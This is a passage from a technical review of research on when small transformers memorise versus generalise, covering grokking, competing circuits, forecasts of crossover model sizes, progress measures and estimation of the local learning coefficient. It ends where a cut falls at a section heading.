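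N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

The formula predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the balls-and-urns runs. Training lasted 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns and 10 million steps with 512. In the longest runs, the switch came later than predicted.

The researchers fitted the parameters to 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and tested the formula on the rest. Across 72 sets of conditions, it predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression. The formula needed one correction, because in three classification conditions the estimates overstated the complexity of memorising a few items relative to copying from the context. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

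### Wider layers memorise more

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLP, the layer of neurons that follows attention, while keeping the embedding dimension at 64. Transformers with wider MLPs behaved more like the memorising predictor, and it took more tasks to make them generalise. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially as the MLP widened.

Because β is an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. If the memorising predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalising predictor takes 1,000, the complexity term is 47 with β = 0.5 and 17 with β = 0.4. If α is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the switch to memorising comes about eight times sooner with the lower β.

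Width probably favours memorisation here because the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. If a transformer could implement both predictors equally easily, training would favour memorisation. The main obstacle is that a long table of tasks is hard to learn and represent, and extra neurons make this easier. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed less data to generalise on modular addition, where memorising has no such advantage in training loss.

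The exponential shape of the curve is less certain than its direction. The training details list MLP widths of 32, 256 and 512, and if the curve rests on those three, other shapes could also fit the data. β is fitted to the models' behaviour and doesn't separately measure how hard complex solutions are for a network. A wider MLP could memorise more because it has room for more tasks or because it learns them faster, and either effect could lower β.

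### When storage runs short

If limited storage forces a model to generalise, a model that has used up its storage should start to learn a rule. Barron and White provide some evidence for this and some against it. Only their smallest transformer, of width 14, could answer the held-out arithmetic questions by the end of training. The model of width 28 got a few of the held-out additions right early in training but lost this ability after about 5,000 steps, much like the transient generalisation in the urn experiments.

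The pattern persisted when every model had the same weight decay and no dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). The largest model was also trained for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, but it still got every held-out question wrong.

Joint training on arithmetic and capital cities counts against the storage explanation. The model of width 28 could no longer fit everything, so its accuracy on the capitals fell from 100% to 88%. This shortage should have pushed it towards the arithmetic rule, but it still failed on all the held-out questions. The model of width 14 did worse at everything, scoring only 31% on addition. Running out of room can evidently stop a model from memorising without making it learn the rule.

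### A race between two circuits

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that learning speed can determine which strategy a model learns even when it has ample storage. They generated a fixed collection of items, each a random vector with a random label of +1 or −1. Each context lists 100 items with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label. A one-layer transformer with a three-layer MLP memorised the labels when the collection had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and copied them from the context when it had far more.

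In their simplified version of this network, the MLP memorises labels, while the attention head finds the matching item and copies its label. The two parts have separate parameters, and their logits are added. They still compete because each learns from the error that remains. Once the MLP has memorised the labels, there is almost no error left to train the attention head.

Let c(t) be the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label at time t. It starts near one half and falls as the MLP memorises. The attention head learns at a speed proportional to c(t), so it succeeds only if

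2 × ∫ c(t) dt > T

where the integral covers the whole of training and T is the time the attention head would need if the MLP memorised nothing.

This gives a test for whether storage or speed is responsible. If the MLP cannot store all the labels, c(t) never falls to zero, the integral grows without limit and the attention head always succeeds eventually. If the MLP can store them, the integral is finite and the outcome depends on which of the two learns faster. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately on 500 to 50,000 items. The integral was finite throughout and grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. The MLP could therefore store 50,000 items, yet the transformer stopped memorising at around 10,000.

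The theory also predicts that the threshold grows as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, because T is proportional to context length. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Near the threshold, some random seeds produced copying and others memorisation, with few cases in between, because tiny differences in the initial attention weights have an exponential effect on T.

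The main experiments used 512 neurons in each MLP layer, so they do not test the effect of width. But if a wider MLP memorises faster, the integral shrinks and copying needs more items to win. Wurgaft and colleagues observed an effect in this direction, and this explanation does not require a shortage of storage.

### Four predictors and their circuits

Experiments on Markov chains suggest that speed and storage are separate limits. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, as in a weather model where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of chains and found four strategies.

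| Strategy | What it counts in the context | How it predicts the next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-Gen | Single states | From how often each state has occurred |
| 2-Gen | Pairs of neighbouring states | From what has followed the current state before |
| 1-Mem | Single states | Recognises a training chain and recalls its probabilities |
| 2-Mem | Pairs of neighbouring states | Recognises a training chain and recalls its probabilities |

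In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind these strategies in a two-layer transformer of width 64, using chains with ten states. They cut one connection at a time by replacing its signal with an average, and kept the connections whose removal changed the predictions most. After small corrections, these connections alone reproduced much of each strategy's performance.

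In the 2-Gen circuit, the first attention layer copies information about each state to the position after it. The second layer uses this to find earlier occurrences of the current state and reads which states followed them, an arrangement called an induction head. In the 2-Mem circuit, the first layer also attends to the previous state, but the second layer averages information about all the pairs of consecutive states into a single "task vector", which an MLP then uses to recall the right chain. Replacing one chain's task vector with another's made the transformer predict as though its input came from the second chain.

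The transformer started with 1-Gen in nearly every case. It then went on to memorise if there were fewer than about 94 chains, and suddenly learned 2-Gen if there were more.

To test whether learning speed sets this first threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the 2-Gen circuit without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. A race between circuits would produce both increases.

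Above the first threshold, 2-Gen was often temporary, and the transformer later moved towards 2-Mem. This took longer with more chains. The time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − number of chains)², so going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 would multiply it by about 25. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimate that the move would never happen with more than about 7,000 chains. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that the models memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

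Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to capacity but did not measure how it changes with the width of the full transformer. Variants of the architecture showed the same four strategies, except for a one-layer model, which never learned to use pairs. To test size systematically, the team built a simplified model containing only the parts needed for 2-Mem. Its threshold grew almost exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs made little difference.

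If these results carry over to the full transformer, a wider one could memorise more chains. A network trained on 8,000 chains might then generalise permanently at width 64 but eventually memorise at a larger width.

### The same predictions from different circuits

The simplified model has no induction head, yet it can behave like 2-Gen when it trains on enough chains and its task vector has at least about 100 numbers. A vector of that size can hold a probability for every pair of states, so the decoding MLP can read the transition probabilities from it instead of recalling a chain.

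Matching a model's outputs to a predictor therefore does not identify the model's circuit. A relative distance of 0 in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments shows that a transformer predicts like the generalising predictor, but not how it does so. A change in width could also switch the circuit with little effect on this measure. For example, a transformer of width 64 may have to rely on an induction head for 2-Gen, while one of width 128 could use a task vector and make almost the same predictions. It is unknown whether training would ever produce the task vector when an induction head is available.

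### Circuits that help each other

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that two strategies can compete while sharing part of their circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each context has two labelled images followed by a third from the same class as one of them.

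The transformer first learned to find the matching image in the context and copy its label. Later it switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorised the third image's label but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, so that copying would give the swapped label and the hybrid strategy would give the label from training.

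They located the switch by combining weights from different moments in a single training run. Once the second layer had first formed, replacing it with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour, so the same second layer served both strategies. The change had happened in the first layer, whose attention heads stopped attending to the previous position and started attending to the current one.

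This sharing helped copying emerge. When the researchers trained a network on data that only copying could solve, it made very slow progress. When they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy, it learned to copy quickly. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if they took it from the middle of that training, after about 10 to 32 million sequences.

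Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the circuits are separate therefore does not hold for every transformer. If circuits share parts, extra width could speed up both, and its effect on the balance between them would depend on which parts it improves.

Singh and colleagues also stopped the switch by changing the data. They reasoned that copying faded because it had to match two different images of the same character, which made it slightly less accurate than the hybrid strategy. When they made the third image identical to its match in the context, copying persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs. Without the change, copying faded much more slowly in the larger model than in the small one, whereas faster memorisation in larger models would suggest the opposite. But the larger model's contexts also had eight labelled images instead of two, so size may not be the reason.

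## Predicting the model size at which one circuit overtakes another

If capacity decides which circuit forms first by changing how fast each one develops, timing the two circuits separately should let us predict the model size at which the order reverses. A correct prediction would be better evidence for this explanation than finding that the order differs between one small model and one large one, because many explanations could account for that difference but few would give the right size.

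Song and Ye tested this on modular division, where many of their models generalised at once despite having ample capacity to memorise the training set. They attribute this to the models learning the rule sooner than they would have memorised the answers.

### Timing each solution separately

The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head and embedding widths from 10 to 1,000. They trained on half of the pairs for a prime modulus p, with strong weight decay, for at most 5,000 epochs.

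Generalisation time is the number of epochs until accuracy on the other half of the pairs reaches 99%. To measure memorisation time, Song and Ye trained networks of the same size on random labels and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%. They averaged each measure over ten seeds, leaving out runs that never reached the threshold.

The random dataset had to contain as much information as the real one. The network picks each answer from p + 2 symbols (the p numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so half of the table contains

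K = ½ × p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2)

bits. For p = 113, that is 6,328 answers of about 6.85 bits each, or 43,300 bits. Only the number of bits matches, though. The random inputs are arbitrary strings of four symbols instead of proper equations, so they could be easier or harder to memorise than a real table.

To estimate capacity, Song and Ye adapted the method of Morris and colleagues. They trained models of six widths from 10 to 22 on random datasets of increasing size and recorded the most bits that each model stored. Storage rose by 0.785 bits per added parameter. This is low compared with *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in language models that had seen each fact 1,000 times. An earlier version of Song and Ye's paper, *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, gave 2.16 bits. Its capacity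 runs had no dropout, which probably explains much of the difference.

For p = 113, the training set fits into about 55,000 parameters (a width of 38) at the lower rate and about 20,000 at the higher rate. Both are well below the size at which networks began to memorise first.

### Where the measured times cross

Small models took much less time to learn division than to memorise random labels. Both times fell as the models grew, but memorisation time fell faster, so memorisation eventually became the quicker of the two. Song and Ye compared the model size at which this happened with the size at which grokking began, defined as the smallest size at which every seed reached 99% training accuracy before 98% validation accuracy.

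Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the crossing and the onset had a rank correlation of 0.988. The onset typically occurred at about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing. Other accuracy thresholds and a stricter definition of onset gave gaps of 31% to 51%.

The delays at the onset are far shorter than those for which grokking was named. At p = 113 and width 62, the model memorised first with all ten seeds, but the shortest delay was two epochs. In a single run at width 128, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and validation accuracy at epoch 95. The crossing therefore predicts the model size at which a delay first appears, which is a weaker result than predicting a long delay.

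The rank correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. A larger modulus means a larger table, so the crossing and the onset both rise with the modulus, and any other quantity that rises with it would rank the ten cases in nearly the same order. A better test is whether the crossing adds information to other predictors. Adding it improved a regression that used only the modulus, and another that used only the size at which the training set fits in storage. These results are encouraging, but not conclusive, because there are only ten data points.

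The comparison is also partly circular because the generalisation time and the onset come from the same validation curves, so Song and Ye call the crossing an empirical diagnostic rather than an independent forecast. In models above the crossing, the generalisation time comes from networks that had already memorised the training data, so it may differ from the time the generalising circuit would take to form without a competitor.

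The 32% gap may partly result from how the researchers scored memorisation. They calculated training accuracy during each epoch, with dropout on. When they scored the same networks after the epoch, with dropout off, the memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter. Shorter times would move the crossing to smaller models, but the onset would also move because it too depends on training accuracy.

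### Two laws and a worked example

Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time:

memorisation time = B × e^(γf), where f = K / (0.785 × P)

generalisation time = A × p^a × P^(−b)

P is the parameter count, and f is the share of the model's capacity that the training set would fill. The fitted exponents are γ ≈ 15.47, b ≈ 1.109 and a ≈ −0.45, and A and B set the overall scale. The capacity estimate doesn't affect where the two laws cross, because changing it from 0.785 to 2.16 would shrink f and increase the fitted γ by the same factor.

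Setting the two times equal and writing x for γf gives

x − b ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends on the modulus. For p = 113, R is about 2.14, and the equation has two solutions, x ≈ 3.54 and x ≈ 0.17. Since x = γK/(0.785 × P), the parameter count is about 854,000 divided by x. The lower crossing is therefore near 240,000 parameters and the upper one near 5 million.

| Parameters | Width | Share of capacity filled | Memorisation time / generalisation time |
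| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110,000 | 55 | 0.50 | 28 |
| 240,000 | 83 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 770,000 | 151 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 5 million | about 390 | 0.01 | 1 |

There are two crossings because extra parameters speed up the two processes differently. Doubling the parameter count always cuts generalisation time by 54%, but the effect on memorisation depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Going from 110,000 to 220,000 parameters makes memorisation nearly 50 times faster, while going from 2.5 million to 5 million cuts memorisation time by only 16%, because the model already has far more capacity than it needs.

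The lower crossing agrees reasonably well with the experiment. At width 62 (about 138,000 parameters), all ten seeds already memorised first, so the onset is at least 40% below the crossing. Across the ten primes, the onset was typically 46% below the crossing of the fitted laws, a larger gap than for the measured curves.

The evidence for the upper crossing is much weaker. Song and Ye fitted the laws only to cases in which the training set's size was between 0.22 and 2.75 times the model's capacity, and the upper crossing is at a ratio of 0.01. They state in their appendix that its location is not empirically established. A result for a larger modulus, p = 149, also counts against it. The laws put the upper crossing for this modulus near 3.5 million parameters, so models larger than that should again generalise before they memorise. But networks of width 1,000, with about 32 million parameters,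 generalised an average of 36 epochs after they had memorised, although at least one seed had no delay.

### Why memorisation might slow down exponentially

Song and Ye suggest that memorised examples interfere with one another. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which an update could move the parameters. If these directions are random, an attempted update keeps on average a share 1 − c/P of its squared length for each stored example. After n examples the remaining share is

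(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If learning slows down in proportion, memorisation time grows exponentially with the amount of stored information per parameter, as in the fitted law.

For p = 113, a plausible value of c is 114, one for each wrong answer that the network must score below the right one. With this value, only about 5% of each update would survive at the lower crossing. This value also implies a γ of about 13, which lies between the 15.47 of the main fit and the 11.1 that Song and Ye found when they fitted all the data. But they made this comparison after seeing the fit, and they did not measure how many directions each example actually blocks.

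They have no comparable derivation for generalisation time. In a simpler network that solves modular subtraction, generalisation time depended much less on width, so the exponent b may be specific to these transformers. Whether there is an upper crossing, and whether there is a largest modulus with any crossing, both depend on b.

### The largest modulus with a crossing

For p = 113, the laws give memorisation its greatest advantage at about 770,000 parameters, where it is 3.15 times as fast as generalisation. This advantage shrinks as the modulus grows.

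If the modulus p increases and the model is enlarged so that the training set fills the same share of its capacity, memorisation time stays the same. The number of bits in the table grows roughly as p^2.2, so the parameter count must grow at that rate too, and the larger model generalises faster. Together with the direct effect of the modulus, this makes generalisation time fall roughly as p^(−2.9).

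The greatest advantage of memorisation therefore also falls as p^(−2.9). It is 3.15 at p = 113 and drops to 1 when the modulus has grown by a factor of 3.15^(1/2.9) ≈ 1.49, which gives a critical value of 113 × 1.49 ≈ 168. The equation gives the same value. Its left side, x − b ln x, is smallest at x = b, where it equals b(1 − ln b) ≈ 0.99, and R(p) falls to 0.99 at p ≈ 168. At that modulus the two crossings meet at about 1.8 million parameters, and for larger moduli the equation has no solution, so there are no crossings.

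This prediction is bold because extending the trend in the observed onsets would suggest that grokking always returns in a large enough model. For p = 197, the trend gives an onset of about 810,000 parameters. Song and Ye trained ten seeds at each of 18 widths, giving models of 110,000 to 10 million parameters, and at least one seed at every width generalised without a delay.

The prediction also failed for p = 173, 181 and 191. The laws predict no crossing for these primes, but all ten seeds memorised first at three model sizes for p = 173 and at one size each for p = 181 and p = 191. In the original set of widths, there was no size at which all ten seeds memorised first for p = 193, 197 or 199. When Song and Ye resampled the ten primes used in the fit, the critical modulus ranged from 149 to 193, so the exceptions are consistent with a critical modulus somewhat above 168.

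Song and Ye also measured both times directly for 11 larger primes, with five seeds per model size, and these results are harder to reconcile with any sharp limit. For primes from 149 to 167, the fitted laws located the measured crossing to within a factor of 1.24, a good result for moduli outside the fit. But the measured curves also crossed for all six primes from 173 to 197, where the laws predict no crossing. In 77 of 106 cases, the order of the two average times correctly indicated whether every seed would show a delay.

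The estimated boundary also depends on the number of seeds, because a model counts as grokking only if every seed shows a delay, and each added seed makes that criterion stricter. For p = 197 and width 316, a width outside the original 18, the first five seeds all had delays of one or two epochs, so the model counted as grokking. Two of the next five seeds had no delay, so with ten seeds it no longer counted.

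The best causal evidence comes from changing the training set. A smaller one contains fewer bits and should be quicker to memorise, so grokking should return for p = 197. It did, with an onset at about 760,000 parameters when training on 40% of the pairs, 210,000 on 30% and 110,000 on 25%. However, the laws alone would have predicted a return only below about a third of the pairs. They assume that generalisation time does not depend on the share of pairs used for training, and slower generalisation from less data could explain why grokking returned already at 40%.

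### First is not final

The crossing predicts which solution the network learns first, but not which one it ends up using, because networks above the onset memorise and then usually generalise. In Varma and colleagues' account, the final outcome depends on which circuit is more efficient, and that can be the one the network learns more slowly.

A larger model can memorise first and still need less data to generalise, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the critical dataset size fell with width. Likewise, correctly predicting the onset of memorisation would not show that capacity decides the final circuit. But a network that memorises first may keep that circuit if its training budget runs out before it generalises.

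### Recalibrating for each new setting

Song and Ye repeated the comparison, changing one part of the setup at a time. In many cases they could not locate both the crossing and the onset, because the curves did not cross within the measured range or some runs at smaller sizes never finished.

| What they changed | Cases with both sizes located | Typical gap between onset and crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
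| Scale of the initial weights | 5 of 15 | 27% |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 63% |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 26% |
| Share of pairs used for training | 14 of 25 | 43% |
| Number of layers | 2 of 25 | – |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 59% |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 60% |

The predicted order across primes was often correct. It was perfect for addition, and also when 30% or 40% of the pairs were used for training. But the gap between predicted and actual onset varied so much that a correction learned in one setting would give wrong answers in another. For example, applying the 32% correction from the main experiment to addition would make the predicted onset about 65% too high.

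There are too few results for depth and initial scale to support a conclusion. For the other settings, adding the crossing to a regression that already included the modulus and the altered setting helped detectably only when the share of training pairs varied.

A programming error also limits how far the results apply. It gave every symbol in the input the same position, so the order of the two numbers affected the networks' output only because each symbol can't attend to later ones. In a transformer without this error, one circuit might overtake the other at a different model size.

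### Other forecasts of a critical size

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used training loss instead of speed to predict the model size at which a diffusion model switches from generalising to memorising. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new samples from pure noise. The training data were N points drawn from K clusters, and the model was a mixture of M clusters. When M equals K, the model can represent the true source of the data, and when M equals N, it can place a cluster on each training point.

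Buchanan and colleagues compared two hand-built models, one that encodes the true clusters and one that stores M of the N training points exactly. The storing model's extra loss is proportional to 1 − M/N, so it shrinks as the model grows, while the other model's loss stays constant. They hypothesised that a trained model memorises once the storing model has the lower training loss. This implies that the crossover size is a fixed fraction of N, whatever the number of clusters.

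In trained models, the fraction was about four fifths, so a model trained on 200 points would begin to produce mostly copies at around 160 clusters. The predictions were typically within one or two clusters, including for combinations of settings left out of the fit. The straight-line relationship came from the theory, but the value of four fifths came from fitting how much each noise level counts in the loss. The model's form also matched the data exactly, which helped the predictions and won't be the case for language models.

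Larger models memorise in this setting because memorising gives the lowest possible training loss. The switch is visible as a rise in test loss when the model begins to copy. Speed matters for diffusion models as well. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes a long period in which a model generalises before it memorises, and this period lengthens as the training set grows. The paper reports that, for one simple type of network, the timescales of generalising and memorising both follow from the curvature of the loss before training begins. If that worked for transformers, researchers could forecast a crossover without timing any complete runs.

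Wang and colleagues predicted the size of the smallest language model that reaches the best possible test loss on missing facts in a knowledge graph. They measured a graph's complexity by how unpredictable the next entity and link type can be in a random walk through it. On synthetic graphs, the best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of complexity, and a straight line explained 85% of the variation. They then applied the line to a real graph with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts, which they had left out of the fit, and the predicted size was very close to the observed one. They tested the forecast on only this one graph. They also did not identify the circuits inside the models, so the best size may not be the size at which one circuit replaces another.

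Morris and colleagues predicted how well an observer could tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, then tested the predictions on much larger models. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three dataset sizes, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with 124 million parameters, the measured middle score was 0.66, compared with a predicted 0.75. The errors were largest where the curve was steepest. Forecasts of a crossover may have the same weakness, because the curve is often steepest at the switch.

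### How to make a forecast

These studies suggest a procedure for testing whether capacity causes a switch between two circuits.

1. Choose a criterion in advance, such as the time to reach 99% accuracy, the parameter norm at equal logits or the training loss. Each can give a different crossover size.
2. Isolate each circuit. Random labels isolate memorisation, provided that the inputs have the same format and symmetries as the real task. For the generalising circuit, one option is to train on the full table, as Varma and colleagues did before their ungrokking experiments.
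3. Measure both circuits at several small sizes with many seeds. If a run stops before it reaches the threshold, record its time as a lower limit instead of leaving it out.
4. Fit more than one formula to each set of measurements and extrapolate all of them. If they disagree about the crossover, the forecast is no more precise than that disagreement.
5. Publish the predicted size, then train larger models on both sides of it and check which circuit they use. Compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as the trend in earlier crossovers or the size at which the training set fits in storage.

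Leaving out unfinished runs can badly distort a forecast. For p = 113 and width 56, Song and Ye's formula for the full range of data gives a memorisation time of about 2,700 epochs. When they let two such networks train for longer, memorisation took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs. At widths 50 and 52, memorisation had not finished after 30,000 epochs.

Memorisation is too slow to time below about 110,000 parameters, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a crossing. The lower crossing is at about 240,000, so the usable measurements begin at nearly half the size to be predicted. On the ten main primes, Song and Ye measured both curves on either side of the crossing, so they located it by interpolation. They also extrapolated to larger moduli, but did that analysis after collecting the data.

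Other relationships with width might let researchers extrapolate further. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, for example, the complexity penalty shrank steadily as the MLP widened, so researchers could fit this trend on narrow transformers and predict when a much wider one would start to memorise its tasks.

The second step is hardest for two circuits that both generalise. Fixing every attention weight at 1 isolates the Pizza, but there may be no pure Clock to measure. If there isn't, researchers would have to predict a continuous quantity, such as gradient symmetricity at a given width, instead of a size at which one algorithm replaces the other.

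## Detecting a switch that accuracy does not show

Researchers use two kinds of measurement to look for switches that accuracy does not show. A progress measure tracks the growth of a circuit they already understand. A complexity measure, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), can be used without understanding the circuit, but it shows only that the network has changed, not which circuit it now uses.

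### Keeping or removing the key frequencies

The best-known progress measures come from a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. They wrote its logits as a sum of waves in the two inputs, a and b, which let them delete some frequencies and keep others. The finished circuit used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except a constant term and the waves at the five key frequencies. It falls once those frequencies contain a useful solution. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion should have little effect on a memorising circuit, because its output is spread over many frequencies, but it should remove nearly all the performance of a network that relies on the trigonometric circuit.

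| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies to answer its training pairs, although neither training loss nor test loss showed this. Excluded loss tests whether the network depends on the circuit, which makes it stronger evidence than restricted loss alone, since a network can contain a good circuit while still getting its answers from memory.

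The measures worked on four more runs with different random seeds. Removing the key frequencies from the finished networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, whereas guessing at random among 113 answers gives about 4.7. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss.

However, researchers had to analyse each finished network before they could calculate either measure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. A measure built this way could miss a circuit that the network relied on halfway through training and later dropped. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a switch will happen.

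The key frequencies also differ between seeds. Another run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, so a restricted loss built for the main run would not detect that run's circuit, even though both networks used the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This gave broadly similar curves and does not require a list of key frequencies.

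Even a list of key frequencies made for the right network can be incomplete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measured restricted loss in networks that add and networks that subtract. Keeping only the key frequencies left a loss of about 0.00000005 for addition but 0.71 for subtraction, because the subtraction network also depended on frequencies that did not qualify as key. A high restricted loss therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is missing.

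### Splitting the logits in two

Varma and colleagues used all 56 frequencies, so they didn't need a list of the key ones. They collected the logits for every combination of a, b and candidate answer c, about 1.4 million numbers when p = 113. For each frequency w, the trigonometric algorithm produces logits in the pattern cos(w(a+b−c)). The 56 patterns are orthogonal, so the researchers could measure how much of each one the logits contained and add up the results. They called this sum the trigonometric part and treated the remainder as the output of memorisation.

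In one closely followed run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By about step 1,500, the trigonometric part was giving the right answer a larger logit than the memorising part was. Test loss started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Comparing the two parts therefore revealed the shift about 2,000 steps before test loss did.

The split tends to overstate the generalising circuit, as Varma and colleagues warn. For example, if a pure lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 1 on the 30% of pairs used for training and outputs zero everywhere else, the method would assign about 0.3 of the logit on a training pair to a trigonometric circuit and 0.7 to memorisation, although the lookup table contains no trigonometric circuit. This happens because the training pairs are a sample of the true addition table, so memorising them produces outputs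 that partly match it.

This false signal is easier to recognise one frequency at a time. The lookup table's 0.3 is spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, at about 0.005 each, whereas a trained circuit concentrates its signal in a few. Counting only five frequencies would reduce the false signal to less than 0.03.

The remainder is just as hard to interpret, because it contains everything that doesn't fit the pattern. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the predictions nor the loss, but it raises the "memorising" logit by 5. The remainder can also include output from a second generalising circuit. The Pizza's distance factor averages about 0.64, so the method would classify the Pizza as a weaker Clock and the remaining 19% of the variance as memorisation. If a network switched from the Clock to the Pizza, this measure could indicate that it had started to memorise, even though its accuracy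 on new pairs stayed perfect.

### Structure that a network does not use

A network can also contain most of an algorithm without using it successfully. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, after replacing some training answers with wrong ones. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the networks got 0.40% of the held-out pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

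Swaroop then rebuilt each network from its own weights. The procedure found every hidden neuron's strongest frequency and the phases of its input and output waves, then replaced the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with cosines. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 seeds. Rebuilding also recovered substantial accuracy from networks that had memorised their training data but not yet generalised. A comparison with random weights showed that the procedure itself did not supply the algorithm.

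So the correct frequencies and phases were already in the weights when accuracy was near zero. But rebuilding the network also removed the noise and gave every neuron's waves the same height, so the original network may have made little use of those frequencies and phases. Restricted loss has a similar limitation, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalised earlier with the other frequencies deleted than it did intact. To detect a mechanism switch, researchers need to show which of the circuits in the weights produces the answers.

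### Estimating the LLC

The LLC measures how freely a network's parameters can move before its loss gets worse, but an exact calculation is impossible for most networks. Lau and colleagues estimate it by moving the trained weights around at random and recording how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/ln n. With 1,000 examples, nβ is about 145, so an average rise of 0.2 gives an estimate of 29.

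The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It repeats the following step thousands of times:

change in weights = (ε/2) × [γ × (trained weights − current weights) − nβ × gradient of the loss] + random noise

The step size ε also sets the variance of the noise. The noise moves the weights away from the trained solution, and the gradient moves them towards lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards the trained weights, so the sampler explores one solution instead of drifting to another. SGLD calculates each gradient on a small batch of examples, which makes it practical for large networks.

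If a direction in the weights has no effect on the loss, it adds nothing to the estimate, however far the sampler moves along it. If the loss rises like a parabola along a direction, that direction adds about one half, however steep the parabola is. A steeper parabola raises the loss more over the same distance, but it also confines the weights to a narrower range, and the two effects cancel.

The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings, and Lau and colleagues list several signs of trouble.

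| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sampled loss is still rising at the end | Too few steps, or steps too small, so the estimate is too low | Run for longer and discard the early samples |
| The sampled loss becomes unstable or explodes | Steps too large, so the estimate is too high | Use smaller steps |
| The estimate is negative | The sampler found a lower loss than that of the trained weights | Use smaller steps, a shorter run or a stronger pull |
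| The samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss | The pull γ is too strong | Reduce γ, to between 1 and 10 |

They also recommend checking how often a standard correction for numerical error would accept the sampler's steps, and aiming for an acceptance rate of 90–95%. A lower rate means the errors are larger, so the steps should be smaller. Their appendix gives the opposite advice, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts their explanation.

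For deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, theory gives the true learning coefficient. The estimates matched it closely for networks of up to 100 million parameters, but only after Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler for each size. They used a step size 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest, and increased the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000.

Lakkapragada made similar checks in December 2025. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a narrower layer between them, the estimates followed the predicted curve but were about 12% too low. With 50 units in the middle layer, for example, the fitted curve gives about 3,290 instead of the predicted 3,750.

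Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC for polynomials, where it should be about half the number of coefficients, and again got values too low. Lakkapragada's explanation is that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. A more likely explanation is that some coefficients affect the output too little for the sampler to detect. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth. In effect, the estimator counts only the directions that matter at its noise level, which can be fewer than the theory includes.

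### Following the LLC through training

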